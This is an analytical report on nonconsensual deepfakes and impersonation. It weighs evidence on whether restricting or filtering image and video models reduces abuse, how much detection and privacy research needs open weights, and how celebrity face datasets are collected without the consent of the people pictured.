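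Investigators often have little to examine. Social networks compress uploaded videos and may strip their metadata, and most victims of a live call have no recording of it. Researchers can train software to recognize the traces that particular generators leave in a picture, but compression weakens these traces, and a modified model may leave different ones. Hidden watermarks could help where they survive. TikTok began rolling out a public checker in November 2026, but it covers content made with TikTok's own AI tools, according to NetNewsLedger's *TikTok rolls out likeness alerts and an AI-content checker* (2026). A negative result therefore does not rule out any other generator, open or closed.

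Police raids offer a more promising source of evidence. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to organized groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. It also reports that 13 joint operations with Indian police that year, mostly against fraudulent call centres, led to about 175 arrests. In one raid near Delhi, officers seized devices. Investigators could produce the first real estimate of how organized fraudsters make their fakes by recording the face and voice software on such devices, along with any subscriptions to commercial services, and publishing the totals.

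Companies that run closed generators could check suspected fakes against their own records. A match would identify the source. If the large companies found no match for most of a random sample of suspected fakes, open software would become the more likely source, though small commercial services or deleted records could also explain the result. IC3 could help by asking people who report a fraud whether they saw a face, heard a voice or spoke to someone live, and by asking them to keep the file.

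If the seized devices mostly contained downloaded face-swap programs, the case for restricting those programs would be stronger than it is now, but not as strong as the same finding would make it for sexual imagery. Kamachee and colleagues expect obstacles to deter unskilled teenagers, but a criminal business with staff, money and stolen identities can pay for a commercial service or hire someone to install a program. It still has to get its fakes in front of victims, and it often buys advertising to do so. Whoever showed Skene the fake Carney had a Facebook advertising account, so the payment for the ad may be easier to trace than the software used to make the fake.

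## Does restricting models reduce abuse or move it elsewhere?

A fraud ring that loses one program can buy another. When a model disappears, people who make fake nudes may also switch to another, or they may give up. Nobody has run an experiment on this, but companies have changed which tools are available several times since 2022, and researchers recorded part of what followed. Stability AI filtered the training data for one version of Stable Diffusion, Black Forest Labs released a better base model, Civitai banned models of real people, and xAI gave Grok an image editor and then limited it.

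### A filtered version of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on web images that included pornography. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it used pictures from the same collection but first removed adult content with LAION's filter. The technical report for the next major version, SDXL (July 2023), gives no details about sexual material in the training data, and Kamachee and colleagues believe the company had started including it again.

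They searched Civitai for the words "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" among pictures made with each version. The searches returned at least 179,345 hits for the 1.x versions, at least 300,000 for SDXL and 128 for 2.x. The first two totals are minimums because Civitai stops counting at 100,000 results per search.

People may have disliked 2.x for other reasons and made little of any kind with it. The numbers of customized models on Civitai help test this. Kamachee and colleagues give the number of sexual models for each version and the ratio of sexual to non-sexual models. The last column is calculated from these figures.

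| Version | Sexual models | Ratio of sexual to other models | Other models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

Version 2.x had about 200 times fewer sexual models than 1.x, but it also had about 80 times fewer models of other kinds, so its general unpopularity accounts for most of the gap. The ratio of sexual models to other models still fell by a factor of about 2.5, which is substantial.

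Filtering may also have caused some of 2.0's unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people abandoned it "because it can not generate any NSFW content." Another complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists, which removing adult pictures does not obviously explain. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design and the community's preferences may have contributed.

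The episode is better evidence that filtering changes how people use one model than that it reduces abuse overall. Civitai opened in the same month that Stability AI released 2.0, so people uploaded nearly all of those 37,075 sexual models for 1.x after the filtered version was available. Filtering would probably have done more if Stability AI had started with it, because users would have had no unfiltered model of similar quality to go back to.

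### What a better model added

The release of Flux tests the opposite case, since it gave people a new tool instead of taking one away. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux was released, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then 44.3% of new Flux LoRAs on the site depicted a real person. Among the models they labelled by hand, person-specific Flux models had 721,705 downloads in under five months, while the equivalent Stable Diffusion models had 759,049 over the whole life of the site.

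Hawkins and colleagues attribute the jump to better pictures and to a design that made LoRAs cheaper to train. Some of it may also have come from people remaking LoRAs they already had. A LoRA works only with the base model it was trained for, or a close relative, so someone with a collection of Stable Diffusion LoRAs of actresses had to make them again for Flux, which added uploads and perhaps improved the likenesses but added no new targets. Civitai's growth may have contributed too. The 44.3% share would also have risen without more celebrity LoRAs if people had made fewer of other kinds.

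The jump in "Celebrity" uploads is more informative than the percentage because it covers every base model. If Flux had only drawn uploaders away from Stable Diffusion, the total would have stayed about the same. The increase therefore weakens the argument that one more open model makes no difference once an earlier one is in circulation. The evidence would be stronger if uploads of fictional characters, for example, had grown more slowly over the same months, but the study did not include that comparison.

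### A few favourite video models

Sexual content made with open video models is concentrated in a few model families. Kamachee and colleagues took the ten most used families on Hugging Face in October 2025 and searched for each by name in three sexual and three general Reddit communities, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. The table gives each family's share of the sexual results, with its share of the other results in brackets.

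| Model family | Search results on Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 40.1% (15.8%) | 62.0% (41.2%) | 94.1% (90.6%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% (24.0%) | 7.8% (8.8%) | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% (8.7%) | 15.9% (23.7%) | 4.9% (3.3%) |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% (10.9%) | 5.9% (2.5%) | 1.0% (6.1%) |

Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai but also 91% of the other videos, so the first figure mostly reflects how widely people used Wan there. On Reddit, its share of the sexual results was two and a half times its share of the rest. Kamachee and colleagues classify all four model families as disproportionately used for sexual content, but only one of the three measures supports this for LTX-Video.

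All of these figures rely on Kamachee and colleagues' assumption that people use the same models to depict real people without consent as they do to make sexual videos in general. That is plausible for hobbyists, who can add a LoRA of an actress to whatever model they already run, but less so for teenagers who use a "nudify" app and never choose a model. Search results also count mentions and uploads, not the number of videos people make.

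Because this activity is concentrated in a few models, a few developers could affect a large share of it. The concentration does not show what users would do without their preferred model, and they might switch to the next most popular one. Filtering alone is no guarantee either, since Alibaba reported in one sentence that it had filtered Wan's training data for inappropriate content. Some demand already goes to closed models. xAI deliberately let its closed video generator, Grok Imagine, make sexual content, and in November 2025 Grok Imagine accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions in the Reddit sample.

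### Civitai's ban and its aftermath

In August 2024, Civitai prohibited paid requests for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. In May 2025, it extended the ban to models of real people across the whole site. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe.

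Users organized to save the models before they disappeared. They downloaded more than 5,000 from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent, and its executives had publicly called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice," according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. But Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

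Five thousand is about 15% of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted the previous December, and the site probably held more by May, so most models did not reappear in that archive. But downloads were uneven, so if the archivists saved the most popular models, those may have accounted for much more than 15% of use. Anyone who had already downloaded a LoRA also still had it.

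Medeiros and colleagues found a brief rise in mentions of LoRAs, models and other resources on 4chan in July and August 2025. They suggest that sharing may have moved there from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't show how common such mentions were before it. The rise also came about two months after the ban, so it could have had other causes, such as a new model or a popular guide.

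The posts give some sign that the ban made LoRAs harder to get. In July one user said that people now had to make new LoRAs privately, and that he could not find any for two celebrities he wanted. Another said that a well-regarded maker shared LoRAs only by torrent. The forum's guides led to 156 LoRAs, far fewer than Civitai had offered. A determined user could still train a LoRA, but people who had relied on searching for and downloading ready-made ones had lost an easy source.

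Later evidence about models of real people is limited. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues found more than 29,000 models, mostly on Civitai and the rest on Hugging Face, by searching for words such as "realistic", "teen" and "undress". Those words do not separate models of real people from models of invented ones. Tools have also changed. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* covers AI Forensics' tests of image editors that can undress the person in a photograph without a LoRA of her. A fall in celebrity LoRAs since 2025 could therefore mean that people no longer need them.

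### A controlled comparison from the same months

The most careful before-and-after study, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), covers the period of Civitai's ban but was designed around two other events. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider dropped it. The study measured what happened on 4chan's board for adult requests and on two other sites, labelled A and B.

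For each site, the researchers compared the weekly number of posts in the section for fakes with a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of sections devoted to ordinary pornography. They chose the weights so that the combination followed the fakes section as closely as possible before the events, then used it to estimate how many posts the fakes section would have had without the events. To check whether the results could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected.

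Activity rose above the estimate on all three sites. Site A gained an average of 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week. The AI-generated section of site B gained 103 posts and 11 contributors a week, while its sections for fakes and for celebrities showed no significant change. The 4chan board gained 3,294 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 threads there, 86% opened with a request for fake sexual imagery, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

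Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events mainly moved activity to other sites. The size of the increase suggests that displacement was not the only cause. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or about 130 a week. Even if it was much busier towards the end, its former users could hardly account for the thousands of extra posts elsewhere. Image generators were improving quickly in 2025, which would have raised the number of fakes without affecting the sections for ordinary pornography. The synthetic control would then count this growth as displacement.

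The timing also makes the results harder to interpret. Site A's increase began in March, before the House vote, and may reflect a British deadline for online services that month. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April. Its result was the most extreme of the ten sections compared, which is the strongest result such a test can give, but it would happen by chance one time in ten. The study therefore shows that fakes kept increasing on these sites after a major site closed and a law passed, but not whether they would have increased even faster otherwise.

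Earlier closures do provide evidence of displacement. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite a study of American laws against sex trafficking passed in 2018, which found that two large sites for sex advertisements stopped operating within weeks and that advertisements and visits had increased at offshore sites within months. But these cases involve places where people meet and share, which are easier to replace than a model that took a company months to train.

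### Grok and closed access

In December 2025 xAI gave Grok an image editor that worked inside the social network X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that an abuser previously had to find a tool, supply a photograph, generate the fake and publish it somewhere. On X he could reply to a woman's photograph with a request, and Grok would generate the image and post it in the same thread, so he didn't need open weights, a LoRA or a graphics card.

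The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images posted over 11 days. The Independent reports that the Center estimated there were 3,002,712 sexualized images, including images of men and children. About 23,000 showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

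These are counts of images, not victims, and "sexualized" covers pictures in bikinis as well as nudes. But the scale was clearly large. The New York Times reports that within days the total surpassed the collections on other deepfake websites. Kamachee and colleagues give a peak of 7,751 sexualized images an hour, but that figure is based on a single hour on 8 January and is probably too low. The Center's estimate implies an average of about 11,400 an hour.

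xAI's first response, on 9 January, was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) explains that the company could in theory identify them more easily from their card details, but that experts, regulators and victims did not consider this a solution. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on editing pictures of people to undress them. Engadget reports that the separate Grok app could reportedly still do it, so a user could get round the restriction without even changing companies.

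Fontana and colleagues measured the intimate imagery that remained on X between 19 February and 27 March. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined 50,041 in which it had produced an image. A model flagged 2,643 as likely cases of intimate imagery, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those examined. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%.

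The 3% figure is not directly comparable with the 41% or 65% of January, so it does not show that the restrictions removed nearly all the abuse. Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if the user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied, whereas the January estimates covered any sexualized image. Deleted images are a smaller problem, because the share would have stayed below 6% even if all 1,436 conversations whose images the researchers could not retrieve had been abusive. A large fall on X is therefore likely, though its size is unknown. None of these studies tracked whether users moved to the Grok app, a "nudify" service or an open model.

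Some of the users who remained made repeated requests. Of the 839 people behind the confirmed cases, 170 had made more than one request and accounted for 56% of the total. The nine most active accounted for 20%. xAI could find those nine accounts in its own records and suspend them.

The Grok episode is strong evidence that closed weights are not a safeguard by themselves. A free editor on a large social network produced abuse faster than any known open model. But because the model was closed, xAI could change the tool for everyone on X within days once it chose to.

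### How far the comparison with piracy goes

Kamachee and colleagues base their comparison with online piracy on an 11 to 14% rise in legal sales, which does not measure how much piracy fell. If people buy 1,000 legal copies of a film and pirate 500, and 120 pirates then become buyers, sales rise by 12% and piracy falls by 24%. If people pirate 6,000 copies instead, the same 120 new buyers reduce piracy by only 2%.

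Legal sales also show that some pirates switched to buying. There is no comparable record of people who stop looking for a "nudify" app, and the app's own figures can't distinguish them from people who have switched to a rival. The comparison therefore supports the idea that some people choose whatever is easiest, but it can't be used to estimate the effect on fake nudes.

In October 2025, the company behind the most heavily promoted "nudify" app in Medeiros and colleagues' data gave itself the right to cancel rewards and remove users' credits. Reddit posts mentioning the app then fell sharply, and many of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to alternatives, and in one thread about an app that had stopped working, a user replied with a link to another. This shows that advertising responds to incentives, but Medeiros and colleagues did not measure how many fakes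 people made.

### A study that could separate the two

To tell reduction from displacement, researchers need to measure both the abuse that a restriction prevents at its source and the abuse that it adds elsewhere:

displacement rate = extra abuse elsewhere ÷ abuse prevented at the source

Suppose a ban prevents 1,000 new victims a month at one site but leads to 300 more elsewhere. The displacement rate is 0.3, and the net reduction is 700 victims a month. A rate of 1 would mean that the ban had only moved the abuse, and a rate above 1 that it had increased it. None of the four episodes has figures for both the victims prevented at the site and those added elsewhere.

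Civitai's ban would have suited such a study well. Researchers could have chosen celebrities who had a LoRA on the site and matched each with someone of similar fame and age who did not. They could then have counted new sexual fakes of both groups across many forums and pornography sites, for at least six months before the ban and a year after it:

effect of the ban = change for celebrities with a LoRA − change for similar celebrities without one

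Better image generators would tend to increase fakes of both the people whose LoRAs were banned and those in the comparison group, so subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove most of that growth. Counting fakes across many sites would keep researchers from mistaking a picture that had moved for one that was never made. They would also have to track the total across both groups, because a user who lost one actress's LoRA might choose another actress from the comparison group. Researchers could use digital fingerprints of the banned files to find which ones people had uploaded again, then check whether the fakes returned too.

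Some of this is still possible, since archives of old forum posts exist and Ghosh and colleagues offer their count of paid requests as a baseline for the ban. Private victims are harder to study because their pictures often circulate in closed chats. Studying them would require reports from schools, helplines and removal services, collected the same way before and after a restriction. xAI could make a similar comparison for Grok by applying one definition to its own records of requests from before 9 January, after 14 January and on the separate app.

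## How much research depends on open weights?

Restricting access to a model to prevent abuse can also shut out researchers. Supporters of open release argue that scientists need downloadable weights to detect fakes, protect privacy and build useful tools, but these kinds of work require different things. Measuring the quality of a generator's pictures only requires sending it requests. Training a detector requires many fakes and permission to train on them. Only studying or changing the inside of a generator requires access to the weights themselves, and researchers might be able to do that on the developer's computers.

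### Training software to spot fakes

A detector learns from examples of real and fake pictures, and it usually does worse on fakes from generators whose output was not among those examples. Researchers often measure its performance with a score called AUROC, on which random guessing gets 50. The score is the percentage of randomly chosen pairs of one real and one fake video in which the detector rates the fake as more likely to be fake.

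For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 fake videos of people speaking in public, using three open generators and four closed ones. They tested nine recent detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of swapped faces and altered expressions. The detectors had scored between 75.6 and 94.3 on an earlier benchmark, but scored between 44.0 and 69.7 on the new videos. Human volunteers recognized 52.6% of the fakes and wrongly called 24% of the real videos fake.

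Other recent papers also report that detectors transfer badly. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that open-source detectors' scores fell by roughly half on fakes shared on social media in 2024, and that no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. In *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), detectors trained on one generator's output performed substantially worse on output from seven others. The mix of demographic groups stayed the same, so the change of generator was probably the main cause.

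Newer training examples can help. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on one open generator at a time. They used only the videos of official statements, a category with 71 real clips and a fake counterpart of each. The table shows the detector's AUROC on the closed generators.

| Detector trained on | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 66.5 | 71.0 | 76.6 | 88.3 |
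| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8 | 69.9 | 95.6 | 93.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 88.5 | 50.6 | 80.5 | 87.8 |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 74.3 |

Training on fakes from HunyuanVideo made the detector much better at catching fakes from Grok and Veo, and somewhat better at catching those from Wan 2.6. This is good evidence that an open generator can help defend people against closed ones. But the benefit depended on which open generator was used. Training on fakes from Wan 2.2 lowered the detector's performance on Kling to chance, and training on fakes from LTX 2.3 made it worse on three of the four closed generators.

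The researchers trained the detector on finished videos, without using HunyuanVideo's weights directly. The weights mattered because they let the researchers make videos they were free to train on. They had bought the closed models' videos through Higgsfield, a commercial platform whose terms forbid using the videos to train or improve any model. Platform restrictions also kept them from using the closed generators to make fake official statements, which are an obvious thing for a detector to look for. Different terms would have removed both obstacles without anyone releasing weights.

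*TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) needed even less of a generator, only its autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then restores it. Most recent generators work on a compressed version of a picture and use the second half of the autoencoder, the decoder, to turn the result back into pixels. The decoder leaves faint traces in everything it produces. The researchers passed 7,652 real video frames through the open autoencoder of the video generator CogVideoX, which gave them nearly identical frames with the traces added. They then put the original pixels back in random areas so that the detector would learn to find traces covering only part of a picture. The other fakes came from FaceForensics++ and from blending altered copies of real frames into the originals, which requires no generator.

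TwinD averaged 96.3 across 19 collections of fakes, 8.9 points more than the best earlier detector. It scored 95.6 on the collections in which a generator had made the whole frame, where no earlier detector had scored above 78.1. On the four closed generators in the table, it scored between 91.4 and 97.4 without training on fakes from any of them. Leaving out the reconstructed frames lowered the score on whole-frame fakes by about 18 points.

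This weakens the argument that detection research needs every new likeness-preserving generator to be open. An autoencoder cannot place a woman in a new scene, because it only reconstructs the picture it receives. A company could therefore publish its autoencoder, or run researchers' photographs through it for them, and keep the rest of the model private. TwinD didn't need the autoencoders of the generators it was tested on, though it did need a public one. Its practical weaknesses are that added noise and shrinking the picture both hurt it more than they hurt earlier detectors, and that future decoders may leave different traces.

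Some researchers try to train detectors without fakes. The detector in *μFlow* (2026) learns only from real portraits and is then tested on fakes.

### Invented faces in place of scraped ones

Face-recognition networks learn from many photographs of each person, which developers have usually collected from the web without asking. Some of the best-known collections, including MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, were withdrawn because of privacy concerns. Generated pictures of invented people could replace them, but the generator has to preserve a likeness, showing the same invented person at different ages, from different angles and in different light.

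Synthetic face collections for training have improved quickly. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that networks trained on SynFace, an early synthetic collection, averaged 74.75% accuracy at judging whether two photographs showed the same person. Training on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 500,000 real photographs, gave 94.79%. The best synthetic collection in *Vec2Face* (2024) reached 93.52%. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) reported 94.93%, the first time a synthetic collection had beaten CASIA-WebFace on average across the five standard tests.

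That result took 12 million synthetic pictures, about 24 times the number of photographs in CASIA-WebFace. With 10,000 invented people, roughly the number of real people in CASIA-WebFace, accuracy was 93.89%. Wu and colleagues also found a large gap between their collections and WebFace4M, which has four million real photographs. Only one of the 11 synthetic collections they tested did better than guessing on identical twins, and accuracy varied more across demographic groups for networks trained on invented people.

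Arc2Face, another generator, did better still. In *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues, 2025), face recognition trained on its images reached 95.99% accuracy, compared with 94.74% for CASIA-WebFace and 97.28% for WebFace4M.

Arc2Face depended on open weights because it fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, while Vec2Face trained its own model. In both cases, people who build or test recognition software need only the generated images, which the developers can share without releasing the generator.

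Controlled access to such pictures has already worked. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, obtained two synthetic collections through online request forms and a third, MorphFace, by writing to its creators. They checked whether 24 recognition models would rank in the same order on synthetic collections as on real photographs. Across four error measures, the rankings from MorphFace and Vec2Face had an average correlation of 0.87 with those from seven real benchmarks, where 1 means the same order every time. This was close to the agreement among the real benchmarks. ControlFace10k, a synthetic collection designed for testing, had a correlation of −0.52, meaning that better models tended to rank lower on it.

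Synthetic faces still depend on scraped photographs, because the generators were trained on pictures of real people. Vec2Face was trained on a million real pictures, and Arc2Face on a version of WebFace42M, which holds 42 million web photographs of about two million people. Arc2Face's advantage over CASIA-WebFace is therefore less impressive than it looks, since it relies on a far larger collection of real faces. Once a generator exists, other researchers can avoid collecting more photographs, but this does not settle whether the people in the original ones should have been asked.

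Traces of those people may also survive in the synthetic pictures. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) found signs of leaked training data in all six synthetic collections it examined. In *Have I Seen You?* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), an attack correctly identified which of seven real collections a generator was trained on in 54.5% of cases, though it did not identify individual people. Some earlier reports of leakage were false. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) shows that the usual test can report leakage from photographs the generator never used, partly because it ignores how much unrelated people naturally resemble one another. A stricter test still found leakage in three collections, most strongly in CemiFace. That test did not cover WebFace42M, which Arc2Face was trained on, so the risk from that data is still unclear.

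### Hiding a face from machines

Generators can also protect people in photographs. Recognition software can find a woman's face in her holiday pictures and link it to her name. Some defences, such as the program Fawkes, add faint noise to the pictures to confuse the software. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, argue that this gives "a false sense of privacy", because developers keep updating recognition systems until the noise stops working. Their own program, PerceptFace, generates a slightly different face with a new identity, so that the software no longer matches it to her. It makes the smallest changes to the parts of a face that people notice most, and friends can also recognize her from the rest of the picture. The researchers report that PerceptFace balances hiding a person from machines with keeping her recognizable to friends better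 than earlier methods did.

PerceptFace is available as code and through a public programming interface, so nobody has to download a model to use it. But using the interface means sending the unprotected photograph to someone else's server, which people worried about privacy have good reason to avoid. Software that runs on their own computers is better for this purpose. This supports releasing anonymizers, which change a person's identity, but gives little support to releasing generators that reproduce it.

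The protection may not work against every way of copying a face. An adapter such as InstantID uses a face embedding, so altering the embedding might be enough to stop it from copying the face. But a LoRA trained on several protected photographs could still learn the features that let the woman's friends recognize her.

### Dubbing, avatars and portraits

Dahan and colleagues suggest using ID-LoRA for dubbing and speech aids, but their paper shows what the software can do, not whether it has helped anyone in these ways. They trained it only on English clips, left work across languages for later, and did not test it with people who have speech impairments.

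Dahan and colleagues needed the weights, or something close to them, because their research changed LTX-2's internals. The generated speech had a word error rate of 25.2% when the voice recording had ordinary time positions, and 11.3% with the negative positions they introduced. They could not have tried this through a website that accepts a photograph, a recording and a description. Because Lightricks had published the weights, a university group could do the training on a single graphics card.

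A person who wants an avatar needs only a service that works. The closed model Kling had a lower word error rate than ID-LoRA on two of the three sets of test clips (4.6% against 10.6%, and 4.0% against 5.4%) and a slightly higher one on the third. Intelligible speech is especially important to someone who uses an avatar to talk, so a closed service might suit her just as well, but she would depend on the company to keep offering it. Consent is easy to establish when the user is the person depicted, so a service that required proof of it would turn away few people like her.

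Research on portrait tools also depends on open weights. In *Say Cheese!*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that changes the pose or camera angle in a portrait while preserving details such as clothes and make-up. They modified the open image model SDXL and added a second network that feeds it fine details from the reference image, which they could not have done through an ordinary website. They trained the tool on about 24,000 sets of portraits scraped from the web.

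### Testing generators, and what withholding costs

Researchers can measure the quality of a generator's images without its weights, as Xu and colleagues did when they scored OpenAI's closed model alongside open ones. They also suspected that the closed model had already learned some faces from television during training. The weights might not have been enough to test this, since the direct way to check is to look at the training data.

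Such tests can also avoid using real people. For *MIBE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated 80 synthetic reference subjects, 30 of them human, with OpenAI's closed GPT-Image-1. They prompted six generators, some open and some closed, for scenes with two to eight of these subjects, and human judges compared 4,020 pairs of results. The researchers also trained software to predict which picture the judges would prefer. Its predictions matched the judges' choices on 92.2% of the pairs, and on 88.4% of those from generators not used in its training.

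*MIBE* uses invented people who have never appeared on television, so it avoids the problem that Xu and colleagues ran into. But it has only one studio picture of each person, so it cannot show how much a real face varies between photographs, which Xu and colleagues needed to know to measure copying. *MIBE* is better suited to checking whether everyone is present, has the right features and is doing what was described.

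Chen and colleagues trained their software partly on pictures from Nano Banana, a closed model, so closed weights do not always prevent researchers from training on a model's output. The obstacle Shykula and colleagues met came from one platform's terms.

Other researchers have had to leave out comparisons because a model was unavailable. Dahan and colleagues could not compare ID-LoRA with Audiobox, a closed system that clones a voice and adds background sounds, because it was no longer accessible. Xu and colleagues left out DynamicID, a rival multi-person model, because they could get neither its code nor its weights. Missing data can be just as damaging. Vidal and colleagues recall that early face-recognition networks were hard to replicate because companies had trained them on private photographs. These cases show that withholding models and data hinders research, but they are too few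 and too different to show how much.

Developers could reduce the loss to research without publishing weights. They could allow approved researchers to train detectors on a model's output, keep old versions running, and let researchers run their own code on the model without taking a copy. Shykula and colleagues already share their videos on similar terms, through a form that asks for the applicant's affiliation and purpose. But such arrangements require someone to approve each request. An independent researcher may have no affiliation to give, and a company could turn down a study that might embarrass it.

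## Do celebrities need to consent to face datasets?

To copy a face well, a generator has to learn how one person's face varies from photograph to photograph. Developers therefore look for people with many pictures online, and celebrities have the most. WithAnyone describes collecting about a million pictures of some 3,000 celebrities from the web, and the steps it describes don't include asking any of them. Celebrities have good reasons to want a say in this, but protection from impersonation is a weak one, because the finished generator can also copy the faces of people who were never in the dataset.

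### Building MultiID-2M

Xu and colleagues built their collection, MultiID-2M, in four steps. They first searched Google Images for celebrities' names and kept the pictures with exactly one face. A search for an actress may also return pictures of her co-stars, so software computed a face embedding for each picture, grouped similar embeddings and discarded the outliers. People then checked the results. This left hundreds of reference images for each celebrity, and central embeddings to represent them.

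Next, the team looked for group photos by combining several names with phrases such as "award ceremony". By then they had more than 20 million images. In the third step, software compared every face in the group photos with the celebrities' central embeddings and gave it the identity of the closest one if the similarity passed a threshold. The threshold is 0.4 in the paper's main text and 0.5 in its appendix, which correspond to angles of about 66 and 60 degrees. The lower threshold recognizes more faces in bad light or at odd angles, but it also gives more strangers' faces a celebrity's identity.

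In the last step, the team dropped collages and unattractive pictures, and a language model captioned the rest. Software also cropped out logos and watermarks where it could, although a photographer's watermark is often the only sign in a picture of who owns it.

The resulting dataset has about 500,000 group photos with identified people, mostly from China and the United States. It also has group photos in which the software recognized nobody, 1.5 million according to the main text and one million according to the appendix. These photos weaken the claim that this is a collection of celebrities, because a picture from an award ceremony can include somebody's husband, a bodyguard or a waiter. The software also computed embeddings for the faces in millions of pictures that the team later threw away.

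The public release lists the pictures' web addresses, boxes around the faces, an identity number for each recognized person, and face embeddings. Listing addresses avoids redistributing other people's photographs. If a website deletes a picture, nobody can download it from there, but its embedding stays in the file. The identity numbers give little anonymity, because anyone with a photograph of an actress could compute her embedding with the same network and look for the closest match.

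The team released WithAnyone's companion test set, *MultiID-Bench*, less cautiously. Its 433 test cases contain the photographs themselves. These cases come from the people who appeared least often in MultiID-2M, so the team is directly redistributing the faces of some of the least photographed people in the collection.

The October 2025 preprint has no ethics statement between its conclusion and its references. A later version appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

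### Who can ask for removal

MultiID-2M's terms allow academic use only and offer removal at the request of a "rights holder". The obvious rights holder in a photograph is the photographer or agency that owns the copyright, and an actress photographed on a red carpet usually owns none of the pictures. She might claim rights in her own likeness, but the terms don't make clear whether that would be enough. Someone the software never recognized would also have trouble finding out that she is in the dataset.

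Other researchers have used similar wording. *MMPB* (2025), a test of how well AI models handle personal requests, offers removal to the "original author" of an image. It would then stop distributing the file and provide only its web address, as MultiID-2M does from the start. *MoLE* (2024) is more careful with its collection of human images. Its researchers review each applicant's qualifications, purpose and possible risks before granting access, and commit to protecting people who do not want their images included.

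People have long confused the photographer's permission with the subject's. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) recalls a 2007 dispute over Virgin Mobile's use of a schoolgirl's picture in its advertising. The photographer had shared it under a Creative Commons licence, a standard form of permission to reuse a work. Such a licence covers copyright and cannot give the girl's consent for her. *Creative Commons Biometrics* describes how people who built face-recognition datasets came to treat these licences as meaning "free and legal for all".

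*Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set* (2023) takes a stricter approach to copyright than MultiID-2M. Its makers took celebrities' names from the film site IMDb and downloaded only pictures in the public domain or under licences that allowed modification and commercial use. They had trouble finding enough pictures, and some people ended up with far fewer than others. They argue that including only publicly known people secures the dataset's legal basis. This approach treats photographers better, but it gives celebrities no more say over the use of their pictures.

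Copies make removal harder still. In January 2026, the Hugging Face user vcbe123 duplicated the *MultiID-2M* collection under a separate account. The user may have wanted a backup, and the duplicate carries the same licence. But if the original team deleted a person's entries, they would remain in the duplicate until its owner deleted them too, and in every copy on a private computer. The deletion also wouldn't change models already trained on that person's pictures.

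Even a single copy of a photograph can take days to remove. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) describes what happened to JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women making facial expressions for research. An exhibition displayed the pictures in 2019 without permission, visitors photographed them, and one woman's face ended up for sale at Getty Images. An experienced researcher who knew exactly which picture he meant had to send several emails and make intercontinental phone calls over several days before Getty took it down.

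### MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal

In 2016, Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million photographs of roughly 100,000 people. Its makers started from a list of a million names. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) describes how such a list of "notable people" on the internet came to include private people, journalists and outspoken privacy advocates, none of whom had consented. Collecting people by name makes it easy to include someone who has only written articles under her own name.

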